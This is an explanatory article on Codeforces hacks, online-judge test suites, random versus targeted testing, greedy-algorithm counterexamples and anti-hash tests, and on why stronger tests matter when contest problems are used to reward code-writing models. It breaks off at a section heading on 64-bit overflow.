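# Hacks and tests against wrong shortcuts in competitive programming, and their use in rewards for code models

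## What a hack is and why it matters for rewarding code models

Competitive programmers write short programs to solve precisely stated problems in timed contests. A website called an online judge runs each program on a set of test inputs and reports whether it passed. No finite set of tests covers every possible input, so wrong programs sometimes pass. On Codeforces, one of the best-known online judges, a contestant who finds a mistake in someone else's program can submit an input, called a hack, that makes the program fail.

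Hacks, which are inputs that break wrong programs, now have a use outside contests. Companies and university groups train language models to write code by giving them contest problems and rewarding the programs that pass the tests. If a wrong program passes, the model gets the same reward as for a correct one, and training makes similar programs more likely. Adding hacks to the tests can make more of these wrong programs fail.

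### How a site judges a program

A problem statement describes a task, the input format and the constraints, which are limits that every input will respect. It also sets a time limit and a memory limit. In one invented example, the task is to print the whole part of the square root of n, where n is a whole number between 1 and 10^18. A contestant sends in a program, called a submission, and the site runs it on a test suite whose contents are usually hidden during the contest.

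Mike Mirzayanov, who created Codeforces and posts there as MikeMirzayanov, set out the conditions in the site's formal rules. A program passes a test if it ends normally, stays within both limits and prints the correct answer. Otherwise the contestant receives a verdict that names the kind of failure:

- *Wrong answer*: the output is incorrect.
- *Time limit exceeded*: the program did not finish in time.
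- *Runtime error*: the program crashed, for instance by dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array.
- *Memory limit exceeded*: the program tried to use more memory than the statement allows.

A submission must pass every test. The time limit matters as much as the answer, because many problems are easy to solve slowly. A program that tried 1, 2, 3 and so on would always find the right square root, but for the largest n it would need a billion steps and exceed a strict time limit.

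The people who set the problem write several auxiliary programs for the test suite in advance. A generator produces test inputs, because many are too large or complex to write by hand, according to the glossary of *CodeContests+* (2025), a dataset of contest problems with tests. A validator checks that an input obeys the constraints. A reference solution is a program that the setters trust, and its output on each input serves as the expected answer. A checker decides whether the contestant's output is correct. Often it only compares two texts, but some problems allow many right answers. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for any graph with certain connections. The checker has to read the submitted graph and verify the connections, because comparing it with one fixed graph would reject correct programs.

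*AutoCode* (2025), which describes a system of language models that prepare contest problems, uses the validator to keep correct programs from failing on malformed data. For example, a correct program could crash if the square-root tests included the input n = −4. Codeforces requires a validator for every problem, and its guide to writing one mentions that even the setters of the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, made this kind of mistake. The generator guards against the opposite error, accepting wrong or slow programs, by supplying tests varied enough to catch them.

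During an ordinary Codeforces round, the site runs submissions on only a small part of the test suite, called the pretests. In the preliminary rules of Codeforces, Mirzayanov said there would be two to ten of them and warned that they typically leave out the largest inputs and the corner cases. Passing them shows only that a program is "quite reasonable". The site runs the full suite after the contest ends, deliberately leaving a gap in testing that other contestants can exploit in the meantime.

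### A hack, step by step

Suppose a contestant solves the square-root problem by calling the language's built-in square-root function and rounding down. The function works with floating-point numbers, which in the usual 64-bit format hold about 16 significant digits. For most inputs this is enough. But 10^18 − 1 has eighteen digits, and the computer stores it as exactly 10^18. The function then returns 1,000,000,000, while the correct answer is 999,999,999. The mistake is a real and common one: a commenter under the hacking guide by the Codeforces user qwexd names careless square roots and powers as one of the two most frequent targets, and recommends inputs of the form x² or x² − 1. (The other is hashing with a fixed or badly chosen random seed.)

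A second contestant reads this program, sees the call to the built-in function and submits the input 999999999999999999. The site passes it to the validator, which confirms that it is a single whole number between 1 and 10^18. The validator would have rejected 10^18 + 5, ending the attempt. The site then runs the reference solution, which uses only whole-number arithmetic, to get the expected output, 999999999. When the site runs the target program on the same input, it prints 1000000000. The checker finds that the two answers differ, so the hack succeeds. It would also have succeeded if the target program had crashed or exceeded the time or memory limit.

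To refute the target, the attacker needed only one legal input that produced a wrong result, not a general proof or a way to repair the program. A machine can confirm such a result in a moment, but the confirmation is reliable only if the validator and the reference solution are correct. After Educational Round 188, which awoo (2026) announced, a contestant complained that the validator had accepted a hack whose input broke the rules of the problem.

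A test that picked n uniformly at random from the legal range would be very unlikely to expose this program, because fewer than one in a million values lie close enough below a perfect square to cause a rounding error. The attacker found such a value on the first attempt by reading the code.

### Points and penalties on Codeforces

Codeforces randomly divides the contestants in a round into rooms, of about 40 people under the formal rules. To hack, a contestant must first submit a program that passes the pretests and then lock that problem, which prevents them from submitting to it again. They may then read the programs that others in the room have submitted for it. Under the rules, using text recognition, browser plug-ins or other digital ways of copying the code counts as cheating, but contestants may retype a program by hand and run it on their own computers.

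The attacker can type the input or send a generator that prints it, as long as the generator gives the same output every time. A successful hack earns 100 points and an unsuccessful one loses 50. By comparison, the easiest problem in the original scheme started at 500 points and lost two every minute. An attacker gains points on average only if more than one attempt in three succeeds, which discourages guessing. The site ignores an attempt and leaves the attacker's score unchanged if the input is invalid, or if the target has meanwhile submitted a newer version or been hacked by someone else.

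A contestant whose program is hacked loses all points for the problem. Unless they have locked the problem, they can submit a corrected version, which must pass the hack as well as the pretests, but they cannot see the hack.

These incentives produce targeted tests but not a thorough search, so surviving a round is weak evidence that a program is correct. Attackers see only the programs in their own room, use contest time to hack, and must give up the chance to correct their own solution. The guide by qwexd advises contestants to hack only when they are making no progress on further problems, and warns that a program nobody hacked may still be wrong.

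The idea came from Topcoder, an older contest site, where contestants attacked each other's programs in a separate "challenge phase" after coding ended. Mirzayanov chose the word "hack" instead because "challenge" translates poorly into Russian and because Topcoder might want to keep the phrase for itself. Codeforces also moved the attacks into the coding time. Some of the first commenters on the Codeforces rules disliked this, and one argued that challenges had already been a gimmick for most strong coders on Topcoder, where attacking didn't take away coding time or the right to resubmit.

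### Open hacking and uphacks

In Codeforces' educational rounds, and in its rounds for the lower-rated Divisions 3 and 4, a twelve-hour open hacking phase follows the contest. Anyone may attack any program, copy its code and test it locally. No points are at stake, and an attacker need not have solved the problem. The search therefore becomes more systematic. For example, qwexd suggests sorting the accepted programs by running time and trying one worst-case input on the slowest in turn. When the phase closes, the site reruns all accepted programs on the successful hacks, as KluydQ explained in announcing a Division 3 round. An input written against one program can therefore make hundreds of programs with the same mistake fail.

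The uphack, added later, is a hack made after the contest to strengthen the tests for people who practise on the problem. Contestants used to ask in the comments for a particular test, and the setters would add it by hand. MikeMirzayanov announced that the site would automate this. For a week after almost any contest, members of Division 1, the top tier, may attack any program from it. A commenter in a thread started by ethico gives the threshold as a rating of at least 1900. If the attack succeeds, the site adds the input to the problem's tests for all future submissions.

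A successful hack changes the verdict of a practice submission to "hacked", but a submission made during the contest keeps its verdict so that the standings do not change. One user complained that a program the site had accepted during a round received "wrong answer" when they resubmitted it in a later replay of that round. Some programs marked "accepted" on Codeforces therefore fail the site's current tests, which is a problem for anyone who collects them as examples of correct programs.

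Mirzayanov also forbade uphacks against programs that contain a deliberate mistake. Without the ban, a user could write a program that fails on one arbitrary input, hack it, and so add any test to the suite. Commenters worried that many such tests would slow judging, and Mirzayanov gave the risk of misuse as his reason for not opening uphacks to all users. The ban follows a sensible principle for any test suite, which is that an input that breaks a program is worth keeping if people or models really write programs like it.

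*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) reports 393,382 successful hacks on Codeforces. After one round, the user djm03178 found that not all successful hacks had been added to the official test suites.

### Stricter and looser rules elsewhere

A successful hack has wider effects on the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a community-run site in China. Each problem there has its standard Tests and a growing list of Extra Tests. As Xu and colleagues describe it, a hack passes through the same three stages of validator, reference solution and target. If it succeeds, the site automatically adds it to the Extra Tests and judges every full-score submission to that problem again, so old verdicts can change. UOJ disables hacking for problems whose inputs are purely random or would take too much computation to validate. It also publishes all submissions and all hacks, including failed ones, so its record is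 unusually easy to study. The site has collected more than 2,000 hacks that expose what Xu and colleagues call covert errors, meaning those the standard tests miss, as opposed to the overt errors they catch.

On CSES, a Finnish practice site, an administrator checks each hack before it may join the tests. The guidelines ask for inputs that could break several programs, with small inputs for programs with faulty logic and maximum-size inputs for slow ones. They discourage inputs aimed at the constants in one program's hash function, because there are too many possible constants to cover. Users may also hack a program that contains memorised answers to the known tests. In that case the site disqualifies the program but does not keep the input.

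The designer of a test suite for a language model must also use judgement to choose which successful hacks to add. Adding all of them makes the suite stricter and slower, and may fill it with inputs that were useful against only one program.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for the same problem, a grader scores each one, and an update makes the model more likely to write the kinds of program that scored higher. For contest problems, the grader is a test suite. The standard reward, as *RefineRL* (2026) defines it, is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A reward dataset is a set of problems collected with their tests for this kind of training.

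Under this all-or-nothing rule, every program in the group may fail at least one test on a hard problem, so all of them score 0 and the model learns nothing from the attempt. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) starts from this problem. Partial credit could help, and *RefineRL* compares the standard rule with two versions of it, a linear reward, k/N, and a squared one, (k/N)², in which each additional passed test adds more than the one before. However, a high share of passed tests doesn't always mean that a program is nearly right, because a brute-force shortcut that works on the small inputs can also pass many tests. A program one small fix away from correct may fail almost all of them.

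The rule also determines how much a single hack can change the reward. The table applies the three formulas to a suite of 100 tests, before and after adding one hack.

| Program | All-or-nothing | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails first at test 61 of 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Wrong, but passes all 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same program, with the hack added as test 101 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
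| The same program, with the hack placed first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit doesn't help with a wrong program that passes every test, as the second row shows. If the hack is at the end of the suite, failing it barely lowers the linear and squared rewards. Only the all-or-nothing rule cancels the reward when a program fails a single well-chosen test, wherever that test is in the suite.

In a contest, the test suite is not the only check, because other contestants read the accepted programs and have a reason to break them. Nobody reads the many programs that a model writes during training, so a wrong program that passes the suite is still rewarded. The lack of this second check can also affect evaluation. Hort and Moonen note that when AlphaCode, an early code-writing model, was tried on Codeforces contests, its programs were exempt from hacking, unlike those of the human contestants.

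### Measuring a test suite

A test suite can reject correct programs or accept wrong ones, and researchers measure these two errors separately. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs the suite accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong programs it rejects.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 200 are correct and 800 are wrong. The test suite accepts 190 of the correct programs, a TPR of 95 per cent, and rejects 720 of the wrong ones, a TNR of 90 per cent. It therefore accepts 80 wrong programs, which receive 30 per cent of the 270 rewards. On a harder problem, with only 20 correct programs in 1,000, the same two rates would give 19 rewards to correct programs and 98 to wrong ones, so more than four rewards in five would go to wrong programs. The TNR therefore has to be closer to 100 per cent on harder problems, which are where developers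 most want the model to improve.

A wrong-but-accepted submission is a program that passes a test suite but fails on some legal input. The literature has no settled name for it. Hort and Moonen call it a false negative, while *AutoCode* counts it as a false positive.

Both rates also depend on knowing which programs are correct. *CodeHacker* (2026), which describes an automatic system for writing hacks, follows the usual practice of computing them against existing labels. Labels taken from a contest site's verdicts include the site's mistakes. If Codeforces accepted a faulty program and a new hack exposes it, the calculation counts a correct program as wrongly rejected, and the TPR falls even though the hack is valid. A small drop in TPR after someone adds hacks to a suite may therefore mean that the new tests are invalid or that the old labels were wrong.

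Most tests in training suites come from generators. A random test is an input drawn without knowledge of any wrong approach, and computers can easily produce thousands of them. A targeted test is an input built to break a known program or a known wrong approach. Every deliberate hack is a targeted test, and making one requires a human or machine that understands the mistake. Whether this is worth the effort depends on what targeted tests catch that random tests miss, and on whether the datasets now used for rewards already contain them. A large number of tests doesn't guarantee that they do. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that the roughly 100 tests per problem in *CodeContests+* are so alike that they limit what a model can learn from them.

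## Finding inputs that random tests miss, with greedy shortcuts as the example

The failure density, θ, is the probability that one random input from a given generator makes a given wrong program fail. It depends on both the program and the generator, so the same mistake can have a density of one third under one generator and less than one in a million under another.

### The chance that every random test misses

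A random test misses the mistake with probability 1 − θ, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − θ)^n. The probability that at least one test catches it is 1 − (1 − θ)^n, which Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, use as their main measure of how well random testing finds faults. With n = 1/θ tests, the chance of missing the mistake is still about 37 per cent, and it takes roughly 3/θ tests to reduce that to 5 per cent. A suite of 100 random tests therefore catches a mistake with a density of 3 per cent or more at least 95 per cent of the time, but catches one with a density of 0.1 per cent less than 10 per cent of the time.

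The maximum-subarray problem, a standard exercise, shows how small θ can get. The task is to find the largest sum of a non-empty run of neighbouring numbers in a list. For 2, −5, 4, 3 the answer is 7. The usual program reads the list once and stores the best sum so far, and an easy mistake is to start that best sum at 0. If the list contains a zero or a positive number, the true answer is at least 0 and the program still prints it. If every number is negative, the answer is the number closest to zero, but the program prints 0.

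Suppose the generator produces 20 non-zero numbers and picks each sign by a fair coin toss. All 20 are negative with probability 2^−20, or one in 1,048,576, so a suite of 1,000 such tests has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the slip. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 3.1 million tests, or almost nine hours per submission at 10 milliseconds each, whereas the one-element list [−1] catches the slip in a single test.

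A designer usually generates the random tests once and reuses them for every submission. If they include no all-negative list, every program whose only mistake is on such lists passes. In training, this error doesn't average out over many programs, because the model gets an undeserved reward each time it makes the mistake.

The formula also gives an upper bound on θ. If a program passes n random tests, θ is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95 per cent confidence, a bound that Chen and colleagues give in general form. For 100 tests, the bound is just under 3 per cent. It applies only to the generator that produced the tests, and a program that passes them can still be hacked. In *Generating Test Cases Cleverly*, HighHopes (2019) described writing a solution, comparing other contestants' programs with it on random inputs, and finding no failures. A few hours later, other people had hacked two of those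 programs.

### From an assumption to a counterexample

A greedy algorithm builds its answer in steps, takes whatever looks best at each step and never goes back. For some problems this gives the right answer every time. For many others it is a shortcut that works on most inputs, and contestants are tempted by it because greedy programs are short and fast. Looking for a failing input is easier if one starts from the reason why the shortcut might work:

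1. Write down the assumption on which the shortcut depends.
2. Run the shortcut and a slow but exhaustive program on all small inputs, smallest first, until their answers differ.
3. Work out by hand why the shortcut fails on that input.
4. Enlarge the failing input, or build it into a generator, and check that the shortcut still fails.

Small inputs come first because the exhaustive program can only handle small ones, there are few enough to try them all, and a person can follow what happens.

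In the coin change problem, the goal is to pay an amount with as few coins as possible. Suppose there is an unlimited supply of coins worth 1, 3 and 4. A greedy program always takes the largest coin that still fits, on the assumption that some best payment contains that coin. The assumption holds for the amounts 1 to 5. For 6, the program takes a 4 and then has to pay the remaining 2 with two ones, so it uses three coins, while 3 + 3 needs only two.

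For the same reason, greedy fails for every amount of the form 4k + 2 with k at least 1, which means 6, 10, 14, 18 and so on. It uses k fours and two ones, or k + 2 coins, and replacing one four and the two ones with two threes saves a coin. Greedy is right for all other amounts. It pays 2 with two ones, the only possible way. For the rest, the number of coins it uses is the amount divided by 4, rounded up, and no payment can use fewer.

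Of the amounts from 1 to 1,000, 249 fail, so a random amount from that range has θ = 0.249. Ten random tests miss the mistake about 6 per cent of the time, and 100 practically never do. The amount 6, found by careful thought, would be a correct counterexample but would add almost nothing to a random suite.

### Where the smallest counterexample lies

An exhaustive search needs a stopping point. If greedy is right for every amount up to 50, it might still fail at 51. For coins, Kozen and Zaks (1991), in *Optimal Bounds for the Change-Making Problem*, settled how far one has to look. Let the coins be c₁ < c₂ < … < cₘ, with c₁ = 1 and at least three coins. If greedy fails for any amount at all, then the smallest such amount x satisfies

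c₃ + 1 < x < cₘ + cₘ₋₁.

With the coins 1, 3 and 4 this gives 5 < x < 7, so 6 is the only candidate, and it does fail.

To prove the upper limit, suppose x is at least cₘ + cₘ₋₁ and greedy is optimal for every amount below x. Take any coin from a best payment of x. If it is the largest coin, that payment already contains cₘ. If it is smaller, the remainder is at least cₘ, so greedy pays the remainder optimally and starts with the largest coin. Either way, some best payment of x contains the largest coin. Greedy takes that coin first and pays the rest optimally, so it is optimal for x too. Any first failure must therefore be below cₘ + cₘ₋₁.

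For the coins 1, 2, 4, 8, 10 and 16, an older result by Chang and Gill required checking 385 amounts, while Kozen and Zaks's bound requires only 20. Kozen and Zaks also removed the need for an exhaustive program. Let g(x) be the number of coins that greedy uses for the amount x. If g(x) is greater than g(x − c) + 1 for some coin c, then paying c first and continuing greedily uses fewer coins, so x is a counterexample. The smallest counterexample always meets this condition. With coins 1, 3 and 4, for example, greedy uses three coins for 6, but paying a 3 first and continuing greedily uses two.

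An even quicker rule works for three coins 1, c and d. If dividing d by c gives a quotient q and a remainder r, greedy fails for some amount exactly when 0 < r < c − q. With 1, 3 and 4, both q and r are 1 and c − q is 2, so greedy fails. If the largest coin is 5 instead, r is 2 and the condition doesn't hold, so greedy is right for every amount.

This matters when the coins themselves are part of the input. A setter might choose a familiar currency, such as the American coins 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100. Kozen and Zaks note that greedy is always optimal for these coins, so θ is exactly zero however many amounts the setter tries. Old British coins, worth 1, 2, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 60 halfpennies, can expose the error. Wagon (2011), in *Optimality of Greedy Change-Making*, gives the amount 96, which greedy pays with three coins (60 + 24 + 12) instead of two (48 + 48).

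Few greedy shortcuts have a theorem like this one. For most, a search that finds no counterexample up to some size is evidence that the shortcut may be correct, and the designer has to decide when to stop searching.

### Enlarging a counterexample without losing it

A submission might solve small inputs exhaustively and use the greedy method only for large ones, so only a large test would expose it. The coin example can be scaled up to make such a test. Kozen and Zaks give the coins 1, k and k + 1, for any k above 2, with the amount 2k. Greedy takes one coin of value k + 1 and then k − 1 coins of value 1, so it uses k coins where two would do. For k = 1,000, the program prints 1000 and the correct answer is 2.

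Splitting numbers into two groups with sums as equal as possible needs more care. The largest-first shortcut sorts the numbers from largest to smallest and puts each one into the group with the smaller sum so far. It is correct only if keeping the sums close early on never prevents the best split later.

The shortcut is always right for up to four numbers. Five numbers from 1 to 3 can form 21 different collections, and the shortcut fails only on 3, 3, 2, 2, 2. It goes wrong by putting the two threes in different groups. The twos then bring the sums to 5 and 3, to 5 and 5, and finally to 7 and 5. The best split keeps the threes together and gives 6 and 6.

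Repeating the five numbers gives a larger test that defeats the shortcut only if the number of copies is odd. With two copies, the shortcut puts two threes and three twos in each group, so both groups correctly total 12. With three copies it fails again, because nine twos can't be divided evenly. Someone who skipped the third step of the procedure might never notice that half of the large tests didn't expose the shortcut.

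A better generator adds pairs of equal numbers, each at least 3, and shuffles the whole list. The shortcut puts one number from each pair into each group, so the groups have equal sums when it reaches the last five numbers. It then ends with sums that differ by 2, although an equal split always exists. The designer can vary the pairs to produce as many large failing inputs as the suite needs.

### How the generator changes the density

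In the maximum-subarray example, the generator produced lists of 20 numbers. The table shows how changing only the generator affects θ and a suite of 100 tests. Each sign is again decided by a fair coin toss unless the row gives a different rule.

| Generator | θ | Chance that 100 tests catch the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 numbers | 0.00000095 | 0.01% |
| Length from 1 to 20, all equally likely | 0.05 | 99.4% |
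| Length 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on | 0.33 | practically 100% |
| 20 numbers, but one list in ten is all negative | 0.10 | 99.997% |

The generator in the third row resembles one that *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example of poor design. When a programmer writes a list generator in the most natural way, half of the lists are empty and a quarter have length 1. Long lists hardly ever appear, so the generator is bad at finding most mistakes, but it suits this one very well. Tjoa and colleagues built a system that automatically adjusts such probabilities to produce valid and varied inputs. On a set of software-testing benchmarks, the adjusted generators found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster. No setting is best for every mistake, so a test suite needs several generators.

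The range of values matters as much as the length. Suppose a program should print the second-largest distinct value in a list, but it sorts the list from largest to smallest and prints the second entry. It fails only if two numbers tie for the largest. With 20 random numbers between 1 and 10^9, that happens in about one in a hundred million lists. With numbers between 1 and 10, it happens in more than half of them. Setters who always draw from the full legal range, perhaps because it seems most thorough, make ties almost impossible.

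The shape of the input often determines whether a slow program passes. A common way to generate a random tree is to attach each new node to a randomly chosen earlier one. In such a tree with 100,000 nodes, the average node is about 11 steps from the root, so a program that walks from every node up to the root takes about a million steps and finishes well within the time limit. If the nodes form a single chain, the same program takes five billion steps and exceeds the limit.

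Random tests can miss mistakes when the output is only "yes" or "no". Suppose the number-splitting task were only to decide whether an equal split exists, and the greedy program answered "yes" if its two groups had equal sums. Ten random numbers up to 10^9 can be split in 512 ways, and each split has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being equal. The right answer is therefore "no" for all but about one input in two million, and the greedy program also outputs "no". If the task were to find the best possible sums, the same program would often be wrong on the same inputs. A designer who cannot change the output format has to construct "yes" inputs by first choosing two groups with equal sums.

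Tests can also lack inputs whose answer is "no". In problem E of Codeforces Global Round 19, the answer is "no" whenever a certain number n is not a Fibonacci number. The Codeforces user Geothermal printed "no" but forgot to stop the program afterwards, and the pretests didn't catch the mistake because none of them had a non-Fibonacci n. According to a commenter, the setters hadn't thought of this case until somebody submitted it as a hack during the round.

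Geothermal argues that pretests should include all possible small cases, with many cases packed into one test file. These tests take little time to run. For example, there are only 780 lists of one to four integers between −2 and 2, and a program with the wrong starting value fails on 30 of them. However, this approach doesn't find slow programs or mistakes that only appear with large values.

### Tasks that no practical suite can judge

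Sometimes better generators don't help because the fault is in the task itself. In *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, Forišek (2006) searched problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students, for ones where a wrong program was easier to write than a correct one and still scored well on the contest's own tests. At the time, the IOI awarded points for each test separately, up to 100 per problem.

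Two of the cases came from weak tests. In *Rectangle*, from 2005, two players take turns removing tokens from either of two heaps, at most half of the heap at a time, and whoever cannot move loses. A wrong program scored 70 points by making the heaps equal whenever it could. This works when neither heap is more than twice the size of the other, and the heaps were similar in size in almost all the tests. The program solved every large test and failed only a few small ones that the setters had made by hand. In *Hermes*, from 2004, the problem statement led contestants to expect that half of the tests would have up to 80 points on a grid, but those tests had no more than 20, and an almost greedy program got a score of 45.

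Other tasks could not be fixed with better tests. *Farmer*, also from 2004, gives a graph that consists of separate cycles and lines and asks for the largest number of edges among any Q of its vertices. If the cycles contain more than Q vertices in total, the answer is Q when some of them add up to exactly Q vertices, and Q − 1 when one has to be cut. Telling these two cases apart is the hard part of the problem, but a program that guesses at random will be right half of the time on any tests. With a greedy rule for the remaining inputs, this approach had an expected score of at least 50 on any tests and about 90 on the real ones. Colouring a map-like graph with as few colours as possible has the same weakness, because the cases that need one or two colours are easy and the answer to all others is 3 or 4.

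The coin-tossing argument depends on the scoring rule. If a program must pass every test, one that guesses between two plausible answers has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests. The linear reward described in the previous section would still give that program half the credit on average. So a reward designer who prefers partial credit has more reason to leave out tasks with only two plausible answers.

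Stricter scoring doesn't help with the third kind of task either. A program can count how often a short text occurs in a long one by comparing hashes (short numerical fingerprints) without checking the texts themselves. The program is wrong in principle, but if it picks its hash function at random, no test written in advance is likely to make it fail. Forišek worried about rewarding students for this habit, because faults that appear very rarely are among the hardest to find in real software.

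Forišek drew three warning signs from these cases: a task may have many correct answers, ask only for a number that a random guess gets nearly right, or have a known wrong method that solves most random inputs. Changing the question sometimes helps. *Artemis*, another task from 2004, asked for any rectangle containing exactly T of the given points. A brute-force program that stopped just before the time limit and printed its best find got 80 points, while some correct but slower programs got about 40. Asking for the exact number of minimal rectangles would have made the brute-force search run out of time. The Polish olympiad instead changed the scoring, grouping large random tests with small tricky ones and giving points only to programs that passed the whole group.

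Some wrong programs are also hard to break with any known method. Suppose someone adds a few lines to a correct program that read the input as a list of true-or-false values and print a wrong answer if those values satisfy some complicated logical formula. Finding a test that breaks this program means solving the formula, and no known method does that efficiently for every formula. Contestants occasionally write something similar. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected wrong Codeforces submissions and found 21 that fail only if one unlikely constant appears in the input. Contestants may have planted these checks as bait for hackers.

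This limit applies to tests written without seeing the program. Anyone who reads the code of a planted failure can copy the constant that triggers it. Forišek likewise notes that in Topcoder's challenge phase, breaking one given program is often much easier than designing tests that break every wrong program. But a test that breaks one program may not break the next, because contestants write variations on a known shortcut. In the maximum-subarray problem, for example, a program that treats one-element lists separately and otherwise starts its best sum at 0 passes the test [−1] but fails on [−1, −1].

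### Random testing against partition testing

The advice to cover small inputs, ties and special shapes resembles partition testing in software engineering, where the tester divides all possible inputs into classes and takes some tests from each. If a fraction θᵢ of the inputs in class i cause failures, and nᵢ tests are drawn at random from that class, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ. Most people would expect this to work far better than drawing inputs at random from the full set.

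Simulations published by Duran and Ntafos in 1984 showed hardly any difference between random and partition testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this hard to believe and repeated the simulations with different numbers of classes and different failure rates. Random testing was at least 80 per cent as effective as partition testing in every variation. In one of the original cases, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests spread over 25 classes. When they made the failing classes harder to hit by chance, random testing fell further behind. They concluded that partition testing gains an advantage only by testing more heavily where failures are likely.

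These results are weaker evidence against targeted tests than they seem, because the simulated programs were quite unlike those that a hacker attacks. Their average failure density was about 0.04, which Hamlet and Taylor considered much too high for released software. At that density, 100 random tests fail to expose the bug less than 2 per cent of the time, which leaves little for a cleverer method to find. A submission that has already passed a contest site's tests probably has a far lower failure density, at least on inputs from the setters' generators.

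Chen and colleagues report that partition testing is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures lie, if each class gets a number of tests in proportion to its size. No other allocation has this guarantee. But for lists of 20 random signs, proportional allocation gives the all-negative lists about a thousandth of one test out of 1,000, which in practice means none. Chen and colleagues recommend it for testers who have no information about where a program fails. A hacker who has read the code has that information and uses it to test a tiny class far more than its size would call for.

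Random testing can still be faster than a systematic search. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) compares it with an ideal systematic method that never tests the same class of inputs twice but needs time to analyse the program. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is to sample classes that together cover 90 per cent of all inputs, the systematic method must take less than 41 milliseconds per test to be expected to finish first. The analysis explicitly excludes searches for a single failing input, which is what a hack is. A permanent test suite also spreads the search time over many submissions, because someone finds the input once and every later submission runs it.

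### When a targeted test is worth writing

The value of a new test depends on the share of submissions that contain the mistake, q, and the chance that the existing n random tests all miss it, (1 − θ)^n, where θ is the chance that one random test catches it. If the new test always catches the mistake, it stops an expected share q(1 − θ)^n of all submissions from wrongly passing. A targeted test is worth writing when both quantities are large enough.

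Greedy coin change with coins 1, 3 and 4 may well be a common mistake, but 100 random amounts catch it, so the chance that random tests miss it is practically zero. Random tests will miss a planted constant, but nobody else is likely to write the same program. The maximum-subarray mistake of starting the sum at 0 is both common and hard for random tests to catch. If 2 per cent of submissions make this mistake and the suite contains only lists of 20 numbers with random signs, nearly all of those submissions will pass until someone adds an all-negative list.

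A designer can estimate θ by writing the wrong program and comparing it with the reference solution on, say, 10,000 outputs of the generator. If 300 fail, 100 random tests will probably be enough. If none fail, θ is probably below 0.0003, in which case 100 tests will miss the mistake at least 97 per cent of the time. The next step is to try a different generator, with shorter lists, a smaller range of values or another shape, because it may also catch related mistakes. A hand-built input is better if no simple generator raises θ enough, as with a rounding error just below one particular square.

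This requires a collection of wrong programs. CodeChef, another contest site, advises its setters to think of alternative, slow and wrong solutions when they plan the tests. Geothermal recommends that they write a wrong solution for each category of test and confirm that it fails. Setters will not think of every mistake, but the easy ones take little effort to catch. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), two experienced contestants wrote tests without seeing the wrong programs. A single input caught 56 per cent of the programs, and twenty inputs caught 97 per cent. Reading code and building special inputs are most useful for the few that remain.

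## Building tests that break string hashing

Many contest problems require a program to compare pieces of a long text. Comparing them letter by letter is often too slow, so contestants compare hashes, which are short numbers computed from the pieces. This shortcut fails only if two different pieces have the same hash. With some popular hash functions, random inputs almost never contain such a pair, but anyone who knows the function can construct one, sometimes in five lines of code. An input built around such a pair is called an anti-hash test.

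### Polynomial hashing

A polynomial hash gives each letter a number, for instance A = 1, B = 2 and so on, and combines the numbers using a base a and a modulus p. For a string with letter values s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the hash is

h(s) = (s₁aⁿ⁻¹ + s₂aⁿ⁻² + … + sₙ) mod p,

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. With base 31 and modulus 1,009, the string CAB gives 3·961 + 1·31 + 2 = 2,916, which leaves the remainder 898.

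Two strings with different hashes are certainly different, but different strings can also have the same hash. EDE gives 5·961 + 4·31 + 5 = 4,934, and the remainder is again 898. Programmers call such a pair a collision. Real programs use much larger moduli, very often 10^9 + 7. At that size the product of two remainders still fits into a 64-bit integer, so the arithmetic stays simple.

The method is popular because a program can quickly compute the hash of any piece of a text. It reads the text once and stores the hash Hᵢ of the first i letters, for every i. The hash of the piece from position l + 1 to position r is then (H_r − a^(r−l)·H_l) mod p. In CAB, the stored hashes are 3, 94 and 898, so the formula gives 898 − 961·3, or 33 modulo 1,009, for the piece AB, which matches the direct calculation 1·31 + 2 = 33. Comparing two pieces by their hashes takes the same time whether they have one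 letter or 50,000. By repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, a program can also find how many letters two pieces share from the start, with about 17 comparisons in a text of 100,000 letters.

Other data structures can compare pieces of text without any risk of collisions, but they are harder to program and don't suit every task. Pachocki and Radoszewski (2013), in *Where to Use and How not to Use Polynomial String Hashing*, give the example of *Prefixuffix*, a task from the Polish Olympiad in Informatics. It asks for the longest beginning and end of a text, each at most half its length, that are rotations of each other. They call the official solution "really tricky" and say a hashing solution was much simpler to come up with. Another Polish task requires looking up rotated copies of pieces of the text. The usual structures identify a piece by its position, but a rotated copy normally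 has no position that the program could easily find. Its hash takes only a few operations to compute.

A program can compare the letters whenever two hashes agree, but this can take as much time as hashing saved, and most contestants skip this check. To break their programs, an attacker needs two different strings of equal length whose letter differences d₁, …, dₙ make d₁aⁿ⁻¹ + … + dₙ a multiple of p. With a = 31 and p = 1,009, EDE and CAB work because their letters differ by 2, 3 and 3, and 2·961 + 3·31 + 3 = 2,018, which is twice 1,009. The attacker must then place the two strings where the program will compare them. If the task is to count how often a pattern occurs in a text, one string can be the pattern and the other the text, and the program will print 1 instead of 0.

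### Arithmetic that overflows at 2^64

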